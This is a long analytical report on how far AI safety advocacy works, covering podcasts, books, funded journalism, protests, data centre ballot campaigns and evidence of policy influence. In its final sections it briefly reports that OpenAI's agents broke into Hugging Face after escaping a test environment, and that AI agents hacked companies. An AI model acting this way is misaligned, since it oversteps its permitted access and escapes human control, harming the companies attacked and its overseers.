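Even the number of emails sent measures activity rather than political influence. In Britain, ControlAI gained one parliamentarian's signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures, which is a respectable return on a single cheap video but much less impressive than 80,000 views suggests.

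### Podcasts

FLI and 80,000 Hours both run podcasts of long interviews, in which the host can raise objections as the guest sets out an argument. Scharre, who had dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction, was a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He discussed a danger he does take seriously, that wars could escalate too fast for people to intervene, much as automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes.

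These podcasts have small audiences on YouTube. Trazzi counted about one million views for the FLI podcast. Abramovitch had first credited it with all 17 million of the channel's views, about 12 million of which came from three short films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Podcast viewers also leave early. On average, viewers watched 12% of the length of Trazzi's most popular interviews, about a third of what Abramovitch had assumed.

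Trazzi took Abramovitch's estimate to mean that the FLI podcast cost $100,000 a year for five years. At that cost, an average episode length of 90 minutes and a 12% viewing rate would give about 22 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is better than advertising but far below the best video channels. The figure excludes audio-only listeners, who may well be the majority. The host of Cognitive Revolution told Abramovitch that his audio audience was more engaged than his video audience.

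The case for podcasts therefore depends on who listens. Chen pointed out that fans of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who covers AI among other subjects, include heads of state and of very large companies. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise to audiences like Patel's because they hope to recruit from them. Podcasts can also draw people into activism. Trazzi reports that one interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI. It is unclear from such stories how often this happens, and people who were already worried are the most likely to sit through a three-hour conversation about AI risk.

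### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

A book takes even more of a person's time, and it gives interviewers a reason to invite its authors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 with Little, Brown, a major commercial publisher. It ranked seventh on the *New York Times* list, so it sold well in one week compared with other nonfiction, but the newspaper does not publish the sales figures behind its list. MIRI had encouraged its supporters to pre-order the book, and booksellers usually count pre-orders in the first week's sales. The ranking therefore reflects how well MIRI mobilised existing supporters as well as how many new readers the book found.

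*The Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear, if hard to accept, while reviewers in *New Scientist* and *The Atlantic* rejected its central argument. Readers of even a hostile review learn that serious people believe AI could kill everyone, which was part of what MIRI wanted. But most of those readers may never see another account of the argument.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for reporting on AI. Its fellowship trains journalists in how AI works and places them in newsrooms, which have included *TIME* and NBC News. Tarbell pays the fellows a stipend, so newsrooms get specialists they might not otherwise be able to afford. It also makes grants for individual reporting projects and publishes Transformer, which carried Shakeel Hashim's analysis of the midterm elections. Hashim, who edits Transformer, once ran communications for the Centre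 for Effective Altruism, a charity close to many of the field's donors.

Tarbell's funders have included Open Philanthropy and FLI, which also fund AI safety organisations. In 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News about this arrangement, according to Semafor. A company can reasonably object to being covered by a reporter whose stipend comes from a body its critics help to fund, especially if readers don't know. But OpenAI also has financial ties to the press, since it pays several large publishers to license their articles.

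Tarbell says its donors have no say in what its journalists write, and host newsrooms assign and edit the fellows' work. These safeguards make it difficult for a donor to order or block a story, but they do less to prevent donors from influencing which subjects get covered. If donors pay for ten reporters to cover AI and nobody pays for ten to cover housing, readers will see more about AI even if every article is fair. As with Horizon's fellowships, the people who apply may also share the donors' concerns.

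Transformer's criticism of AI safety super PACs for hiding their donors is some evidence of independence, since those groups want many of the same laws as Tarbell's funders. But a few critical articles cannot prove independence, because an outlet can disagree with its allies about tactics and still share their view of what matters. A proper test would compare a newsroom's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived with coverage at similar newsrooms without fellows. Readers who did not know which articles fellows had written could rate them for accuracy and balance. Nobody appears to have published such a study. In the meantime, a line at the end of each article saying who paid the reporter would let readers judge for themselves.

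### What people believe and do afterwards

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that mainly works through newspapers and magazines, is one of the few organisations that measure what their audiences believe. Its founder said in the forum discussion of Abramovitch's article that it surveys people who have read or watched its material and counts how many change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. On average, 22% changed their minds and still held the new view later. The observatory estimates that it has changed the minds of 1.8 million people.

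The survey result is much better supported than the total of 1.8 million converts, which would require about 8.2 million readers at a rate of 22%. The founder accepts that the audience estimates, which rely mostly on circulation figures, may be too high. Newspaper buyers may skip the article, whereas survey participants were asked to read it. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. A comparison group that read about something else would show how many people change their answers regardless of what they read.

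Researchers have studied older films about other dangers more than films about AI. Harris compares *The AI Doc* to *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, according to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* (2026). Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, but William Adams and colleagues found in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that it barely changed public opinion on nuclear policy. Many people had already thought about nuclear war, and the film mostly showed them what they feared. Fewer people have settled opinions about superintelligence, so a film about it might change more minds.

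President Reagan may have mattered more than all the other viewers of *The Day After*. He saw the film before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. This makes Abramovitch's enormous weight for a president look less absurd, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader.

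Research on climate films suggests that a film can prompt action for a short time. Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed people before and after they watched *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. Afterwards they were more knowledgeable, more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions, but a follow-up a month later found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

In *The Al Gore Effect*, Grant Jacobsen (2011) measured behaviour directly by comparing purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, in American postcodes near cinemas that showed Gore's film and in postcodes farther away. In the two months after the release, purchases rose by about 50% more in the nearby areas. Jacobsen found little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. Cinemas do not choose their films at random, but the two groups of postcodes had followed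 similar patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the difference.

Researchers could try the same method with *The AI Doc*, using the locations of the 786 cinemas that showed it and the number of people nearby who emailed a representative or joined the Human Movement. They might struggle to find an effect even if there was one, because *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in American cinemas, nearly 20 times as much as *The AI Doc*, and many people who saw *The AI Doc* at home would live far from any cinema that had shown it.

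## Protest and mass mobilisation

A protest gives people something to do at a set time and place, whereas a film or podcast leaves its audience to decide what to do next. Organisers hope that news coverage will make the issue more prominent. They also want to show how committed their supporters are, since someone who gives up a Saturday to march is more likely to vote based on the issue than someone who signs an online petition. Marchers meet other supporters and may come back as volunteers. A confrontational protest can also make moderate groups look reasonable, so a minister who would never meet the protesters may agree to meet a think tank.

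### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI started in 2023 to campaign for a pause in frontier AI development. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI lists 13 of its own protests between May 2023 and February 2024, in cities including Melbourne and New York.

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal and has a code of conduct for protests. Its *Organizing a protest* advises organisers to send journalists a press release one or two days beforehand and offer them interviews. The group also uses parts of the inside strategy, such as meeting politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a weekend event with Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Several participants later met their own MEPs.

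Stop AI, a smaller American group, is more confrontational than PauseAI. It wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, and its members have blocked the entrance to the company's offices and accepted arrest. PauseAI's demand is also radical, but its tactics are lawful and fairly conventional.

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, targeting AI companies rather than governments. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London office. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". A hunger strike needs only one determined person, so it suits a movement with few members, but it demonstrates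 that person's conviction rather than wide public support.

### How many people turn up

| Date | Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI, Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at its peak |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's national walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
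| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

Crowd estimates can differ greatly. PauseAI (2026) put the February march at more than 300 people. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). The lower figures are more credible because a journalist's report and PauseAI's press release roughly agree.

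The largest protest reported since then is PauseAI's November rally. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at about 1,000, and PauseAI called the rally its largest so far. The figure needs better confirmation because Mills writes for a small trade site, but a rise from 300 to 1,000 in nine months would be rapid growth.

American protests have been more scattered. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a large technology conference. The October walkout took place in 50 cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes dozens of students taking part at one New York campus. Nobody has published a full count,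 but if each site drew 25 to 50 people, the total would have been 1,250 to 2,500.

Far more people sign up to campaigns than attend protests. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. No more than one in 20 of them came to the November rally, even assuming that only 20,000 had joined and that everyone at the rally was among them. MIRI has tried to avoid a poor turnout by asking people to pledge to march on Washington only if 100,000 others do. Just over 1,000 had pledged at one point in 2026.

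Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said the crowds are small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Recruiting beyond that group brings in people with other concerns. At the February march, participants often mentioned data centres and their use of water, while illustrators objected to companies copying their work.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres have won far more often than campaigners for a pause. In November 2026, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Gage. Almost 20 were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

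The success rate partly reflects where the votes took place, because campaigners are most likely to seek a ballot measure where many residents already oppose a project. But these campaigns also have an advantage over a campaign for a pause, because a local vote can settle the matter without the agreement of Congress or China.

Most supporters want to protect their water supply and land, keep their electricity bills down, or have a say in what companies build nearby. Gage describes an alliance of left-wing and MAGA populists against the technology industry. The local measures don't require anyone to test a model or report an incident. A company that loses in one county can build in another, or change its plans and go ahead, as Google did in Uruguay.

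The two causes overlap more on computing power. Frontier developers need large data centres to train their models, so enough local refusals could slow them down. A national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would do this more reliably. However, it would also stop data centres unrelated to frontier AI, and developers could keep training models in existing buildings or abroad. Someone worried about extinction might support it to gain time, but would still need rules on what developers do with the computing power they have.

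Some organisers are trying to bring the two groups together. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and it called the October walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, and warns that "AI could kill all humans". Protesters outside OpenAI held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

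### The radical flank effect

The "radical flank effect" is the way a movement's more confrontational groups change the prospects of its moderate ones. It can be positive, if the confrontation draws attention to the issue and makes moderates look like sensible people to negotiate with, or negative, if the public or politicians blame the whole movement for the actions of a few.

Extinction Rebellion provides some of the best evidence on disruptive protest. In April 2019 its supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for most of ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. For *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) ran a nationally representative opinion survey, questioning 832 people before the protest, 540 of them during it and 442 afterwards. They also ran an experiment in which 1,441 other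 people saw one of three news items about the protest or, in the control group, an unrelated video about Shakespeare.

The share of people who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Concern about the environment increased slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations between the first and last surveys, without becoming more polarised. Opinions of the disruption itself did become more polarised. The experiment suggests one reason, since the effect depended on which item people saw:

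| Item | Dissatisfaction with government action | Support for disruption | Willingness to take part in activism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion video | Small rise | Medium to large rise | Very small rise |
| BBC clip | No effect | Small rise | No effect |
| *Daily Mail* article | No effect | No effect | Very small fall |

None of the items increased environmental concern, so the experiment does not confirm that the protest caused the rise in the survey. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary were also in the news that spring. Kenward and Brick point to separate polling in which the share of people naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from about 17% to 27% at the time of the protest, which makes it more likely that the protest affected the issue's salience. They conclude that the protest did not lead to much wider mobilisation or better environmental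 policy.

Kenward took part in the protest and helped design the study as a member of Extinction Rebellion, which commissioned the data collection. Brick was an independent adviser, and Kenward and Brick registered most of their analysis plan before testing their hypotheses. Almost half of the original survey participants had dropped out by the last round, which is a more serious reason for caution about the small changes in opinion than Kenward's involvement.

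A newer trial covers two years of disruptive environmental protest in Britain. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from 2,573 people who each read one of 100 real news articles and 649 who read none. The articles, many of them about the group Just Stop Oil, increased support for environmental policies by 3% from a baseline of 47%, but reduced the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5% from a baseline of 54%.

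The articles also increased the share of participants naming the environment as a top national problem by 13%, from a baseline of 13%. It is unclear from the write-up whether these changes are in percentage points. This share would have doubled to 26% if they are, but stayed below 15% if they are relative increases. Vandeweerdt leans towards calling the protests beneficial overall, because policy support matters more directly than identity. In an informal poll of twelve colleagues, six leaned the same way, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to say. The trial measured attitudes right after a single article, so it cannot show whether the effects fade or accumulate.

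Both studies measured public opinion rather than what happened to moderate organisations. The case of Insulate Britain comes closer to testing the effect on those organisations. Its members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the protests made insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes, according to Transformer. But energy prices also rose sharply that winter, which gave the government a strong reason to act regardless of the protests. The case shows that moderates can succeed after an unpopular protest, but it doesn't show whether the protest helped them, because its effect can't be separated from that of energy prices.

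### Why AI may be different

Climate protesters were trying to add urgency to a cause that most of the British public already supported. Kenward and Brick cite research suggesting that people forgive disruption more readily when they think the authorities have neglected a problem. Many people haven't yet decided whether superintelligence is a serious danger, and they might first hear about those who fear it when protesters block a road.

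A protest's effect also depends on its size. Extinction Rebellion's organisers claimed tens of thousands of participants, enough to stop traffic for days and dominate the news. A few people blocking an office door may get too little coverage to affect national opinion, but they may still worry the company's staff and the officials who work with them.

AI safety organisations may also have more to lose if protest has a negative effect. Many depend on officials' trust or on access to developers' models. An environmental charity can keep campaigning if a minister stops talking to it, but an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities may be unable to continue without access to them.

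### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Condemning violence makes an organisation's position clear, but it doesn't prevent others from committing violence in the movement's name. PauseAI's ban on illegal acts is more useful because it gives organisers a rule to enforce before anything happens. However, the ban also rules out peaceful civil disobedience, which the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement used effectively. An organisation that allows peaceful lawbreaking needs training and discipline to keep its protests peaceful, and outsiders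 may still confuse the organisation with groups that threaten people.

### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He expects people with other grievances to take it over, and the policy debate to fill with "untractable or misguided proposals". He also thinks that protests expose reasonable organisations to guilt by association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Some organisers share the worry that a large movement would become attached to one political party.

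The London protests give some support to the first two objections. In February a musician suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI, which would restrict ordinary users without necessarily making frontier models safer. For the December march, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. An assembly might choose strict rules for frontier developers, or might prioritise artists' pay.

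The partisan risk is greater in the United States. Irreplaceable's 18 partners include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and several other progressive groups, but no prominent conservative one. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid the polarisation of climate politics "at all costs". PauseAI US accepts people with any concern about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions. This policy limits the danger of bad proposals but doesn't ensure that conservatives will feel welcome.

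### Social Change Lab's case for one

Social Change Lab replies that experts working behind the scenes have too little power against a wealthy industry. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, it identifies five ingredients of a successful movement:

- grievances that many people share
- a triggering event that makes the danger obvious
- leaders with a compelling story
- money, networks and media attention
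- a political system open to change

Several of these have become more common since the article appeared. The Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings were triggering events, and PauseAI's membership has surged, as the lab's account would predict. Waging Nonviolence found that AI's grievances were fragmented and that most people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it. The marches suggest that the grievances are still fragmented, even though more people now share them.

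Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on the subject for the lab, thinks that many policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complex issues. She argues that the climate movement could include very different groups because they agreed on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. AI campaigners have no equivalent goal. The closest is "slow down", and PauseAI's chief executive told the February crowd that they had all reached that conclusion. But a copyright settlement might satisfy an illustrator, or a cancelled data centre a resident, even if frontier development continued.

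The lab's examples of successful resistance to AI also depended on leverage over companies, not just turnout. Google dropped a Pentagon drone project after its employees protested, and Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike. Both groups could withhold labour that their employers needed. Voters on the data centre measures could block what a company wanted. Most people who march past OpenAI's offices have no such leverage, so they need legislators, employees or voters to act for them.

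Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined public pressure with work in Parliament. The campaign won a ban on the trade 20 years after its main committee was founded in 1787, and many people at PauseAI think they have much less time.

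## How much influence can be shown

After two centuries of study, historians still disagree about how much the British campaign against the slave trade did to end that trade. The influence of AI safety organisations is harder to assess because their campaigns are recent, many of the relevant conversations are private, and new developments in AI also give politicians reasons to pay attention.

### Why credit is hard to assign

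Policy decisions usually have several causes. Before California adopted SB 53, legislators had heard from Encode, from the governor's expert group and from Anthropic, which supported the bill. Nobody can rerun the session without one of them to see whether the result would change. Their shares of the credit also don't have to add up to 100%. If a bill needs both a skilled sponsor and a supportive company to pass, each can truthfully claim that the bill would have failed without its help.

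Most accounts of success come from the organisations themselves, which need to impress donors, or from their allies, as with the comparison of ControlAI and eight other British campaigns. Organisations that fail often close before anyone studies them. The Center for AI Policy is an exception, because its former staff wrote openly about what went wrong.

Private influence leaves few records. British ministers must disclose their meetings with outside organisations, but MPs do not. Influence that blocks a bill can be even harder to see. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws was public, but no vote is recorded if a committee chair drops a bill after talking to a lobbyist, or if a legislator never introduces one for fear of a super PAC. This probably hides more of the companies' influence than of their critics', because companies more often want the law to stay as it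 is.

### Four ways to look for influence

Comparing a campaign with similar ones can show that a group recruited supporters unusually quickly, but not that those supporters changed a law. Researchers can get stronger evidence of a campaign's effect by comparing places it reached with places it did not, as Jacobsen did for *An Inconvenient Truth*, provided the places were alike beforehand.

Another method is to trace an idea through dated documents and decisions. A match between a group's proposal and a final law is only as informative as it is surprising. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that a non-profit influenced a clause, and then finds the group's wording in it. The figures below are invented, and the last column follows from Bayes' rule:

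| Wording | Chance of a match if the group had influence | Chance of a match if it had none | Probability of influence after finding the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| Unusual phrase | 60% | 2% | 91% |

There is little evidence that the Future of Life Institute's call for AI free from ideological bias influenced policy, since President Trump had already used the phrase. The evidence is stronger for METR's proposal on danger thresholds, which 16 companies adopted almost unchanged.

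Tracing influence through documents fails when organisations leave their main concern out of them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French Center for AI Safety, describes a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed the call for AI red lines, but their text named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. If those officials later adopted a red line, no one could tell from the submission where they got the idea.

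Experiments give the best evidence of cause because they assign messages at random. Those on AI have measured attitudes and petition signatures rather than changes in law. An organisation could go further by briefing legislators in random order and comparing the public statements of those already briefed with the statements of those still waiting. But the two groups would talk to each other, so the briefings might look less effective than they were.

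Interviews can reveal things that no document records, as when Dean Ball explained which kinds of comment had helped with the AI Action Plan. But officials forget, flatter people they like and prefer to present decisions as their own. Interviewers get better evidence if they ask what shaped a decision before mentioning any organisation.

### What the wider evidence suggests

Advocacy sometimes works. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945, but that count leaves out the groups that tried and failed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined almost 1,800 policy questions in the United States and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy, while organised interests and the wealthy did have an effect. This favours an inside strategy on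 subjects that attract little public attention, but it is weaker evidence for subjects that decide elections.

*The current bottleneck* cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 53rd. The essay concludes that a single meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that several organisations should repeat the same message. Nearly half of the parliamentarians who were not already supporters signed after one ControlAI briefing, which seems to contradict this. But a signature is not the same as a lasting change of mind, and people who accept a meeting are easier to persuade than people who answer the door.

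According to the same essay, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay says this number doubled roughly every five and a half months, but that cannot be true of the whole period, because even a count starting at one would have reached well over 100. The essay counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically.

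The other measure comes from the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A keyword search misses ideas expressed in other words, and the essay's author wants more money for advocacy. Even so, with counts this low, campaigners are unlikely to have put extinction at the centre of international debate.

### Access in London and Brussels

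Records of meetings show who gets the chance to influence officials. For their ControlAI comparison, lgonza and a co-author collected British ministers' disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory counted senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, and *The current bottleneck* reproduces its figures.

| | British ministers, five quarters | European Commission, 2023 |
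|---|---|---|
| Industry | At least 530 meetings, 314 of them at the lead department | 84 of 97 meetings |
| Others | 28 at the lead department | 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |
| Industry voices for each other voice | 8.7 at the lead department | 6.5 |
| Google's share | 37 at the lead department, including DeepMind | 10 |

The British figures are not fully consistent. If all 314 meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were with industry, a ratio of 8.7 to one would imply about 36 meetings with everyone else, not 28. The imbalance is large with either figure. Google alone met that department's ministers more often than all the non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

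ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers and peers, so its small number of ministerial meetings was partly its own choice. Companies also see ministers about investment, jobs and government contracts, and some ask for safety rules, so the British total does not count only attempts to weaken regulation. The total is also a minimum, because it leaves out special advisers and informal contact.

Much greater access does not guarantee companies the result they want. In 2023, industry had seven meetings at the Commission for every one that civil society had. That December, EU negotiators still agreed on an AI Act with duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Nobody can say how much stricter the Act would have been if access had been equal.

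### Concern, support for regulation and salience

The best series on American opinion comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked about AI in daily life since 2021. Pew worded the question slightly differently in the first survey.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
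| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the first eight months of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was reaching a mass audience. The extinction statement cannot explain all of the alarm. Two weeks before it was published, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of respondents already thought AI could threaten humanity.

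Concern then stayed level for three years, while AI safety organisations spent tens of millions of dollars on campaigns. This counts against any claim that they steadily made the public more worried, although someone who went from mild concern to deep alarm would give the same answer to the survey question. Other surveys found some change. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 Americans in early 2025 and found that worry had grown since 2023 but was still mild for most people. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports that a growing share of Americans saw AI as a risk to their quality of life between 2020 and 2026. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found that the direction of change depended on the survey.

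Support for regulation has been high ever since pollsters began asking about it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, lists a January 2024 poll in which 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the poll. By late 2026, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). These figures do not show that support rose by 14 points, because "guardrails" is vaguer and more appealing than "regulate". Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had regulated it too little, according to a survey described in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

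The priority people give to AI has changed much more. In June 2025, people in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, according to GZERO Media (2026), AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry in a poll covering at least 15 countries. (The pollster, Public First, has no connection with the American political network of the same name.) The surveys used different lists of problems, so the real change may be smaller or larger than it appears. But together with the exit poll from the midterms, they suggest that AI moved up voters' priorities while the share of people worried about it hardly changed.

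### The reported fall from 67% to 36%

Some accounts of AI campaigning say the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this were true, it would be strong evidence that warnings about catastrophe had failed or even backfired.

The foundation's own publications do not support the claim. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the survey, describes one round of polling and no trend. Four months later, Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, wrote with colleagues that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. YouGov, which repeats its questions, found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race rose during 2025.

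A mistaken comparison could easily produce a fall of this size, from 67% to 36%. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 Americans surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about the loss of human oversight. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of the same respondents were concerned about AI dominating humans. Leaving out those who were only "somewhat" concerned cuts that 69% to 41%. An analyst who counted the "somewhat" concerned in one year but not in another would report a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Campaigners should not use the 67% and 36% figures unless someone produces the two surveys behind them.

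### Searches after the 2023 statements

Google searches give a more precise date for changes in attention than annual polls do. In Trippenbach and colleagues' data, searches for "AI extinction" peaked just as CAIS published its statement, which is good evidence that the statement caused the peak. The Bletchley Park summit, five months later, had little effect on these searches. A smaller peak in August 2025 came during a surge in searches for "AI suicide", so campaigns probably had little to do with it.

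Google Trends scales each chart to its own peak, so it does not show how many searches were made. Worried people may also have searched for other terms. The data suggest only that the statement made the public briefly curious, but did not lead people to keep looking the subject up. The figures show no effect from von der Leyen and Sunak's later use of the statement, although that use may have mattered more.

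### AI's rise on the American agenda in 2026

By December 2026 Congress was treating AI safety as a major subject. Newsweek reports that two Democrats and a Republican were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Senator Bernie Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

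Each possible cause of this change should have left different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence it would leave | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| The summer's agent incidents | Bills on loss of control soon after July | The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by the end of July |
| Resignations and warnings from company staff | A further rise in September, with legislators citing the staff | A surge in PauseAI sign-ups, which also followed news of hacking |
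| Company heads' calls for slower development | Legislators quoting them, and weaker industry opposition | Wide coverage and some industry support, but also distrust in Congress |
| Jobs and electricity bills | Voters naming these concerns, especially near data centres | Growing fear of job losses, and victories in 40 of 41 local ballot measures |
| Advocacy | Earlier action by members whom groups had briefed, and groups' ideas in bills | Groups' demands repeated in Congress, but no comparison of members |

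The incidents cannot be the only cause, because the changes began before them. Pew finished its 2026 survey on 28 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In it, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Members of Congress had also been talking more about loss of control before the break-in.

But the incidents did change what legislators proposed. A power to shut AI down is an obvious response to an agent that has escaped its test environment, but not to unemployment. Security specialists may have reacted too. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders, closed before the incidents, but its lead author was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers. Repeating the survey would test this.

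The effects of September's events are almost impossible to separate. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the news was full of reports of AI agents hacking companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The executives probably had more effect on legislators than on voters, 74% of whom told Quinnipiac that they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Some legislators shared that distrust, including Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, who complained that technology executives were writing the laws that would govern them.

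People were also using AI more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used it to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Greater familiarity might have made AI seem more important even without any campaign or incident.

Advocacy has most clearly influenced the content of proposals. People angry about electricity have no particular reason to demand a ban on superintelligence, but FLI had proposed one a year before Sanders did. Sanders could have taken the idea from FLI, MIRI's book, ControlAI or one of the scientists who support it, so the similarity shows that the movement's ideas reached Congress but not which source they came from. The new caucus was more cautious. One of its founders, George Whitesides, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice".

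The most likely explanation is that incidents, jobs and household bills made Congress pay attention, and that advocates supplied some of the proposals it then considered. ControlAI met 18 members of Congress before the summer. A researcher could better estimate the advocates' effect by checking whether those members spoke or sponsored bills earlier than colleagues of the same party and seniority who had no briefing. This comparison could still overstate the effect, because members who accept a briefing may already be interested.

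### Gains that did not last

Policy successes can be reversed, so estimates of an organisation's influence may need revising. RAND's analysts helped to inform President Biden's executive order on AI, which could have been counted as a success in 2024, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

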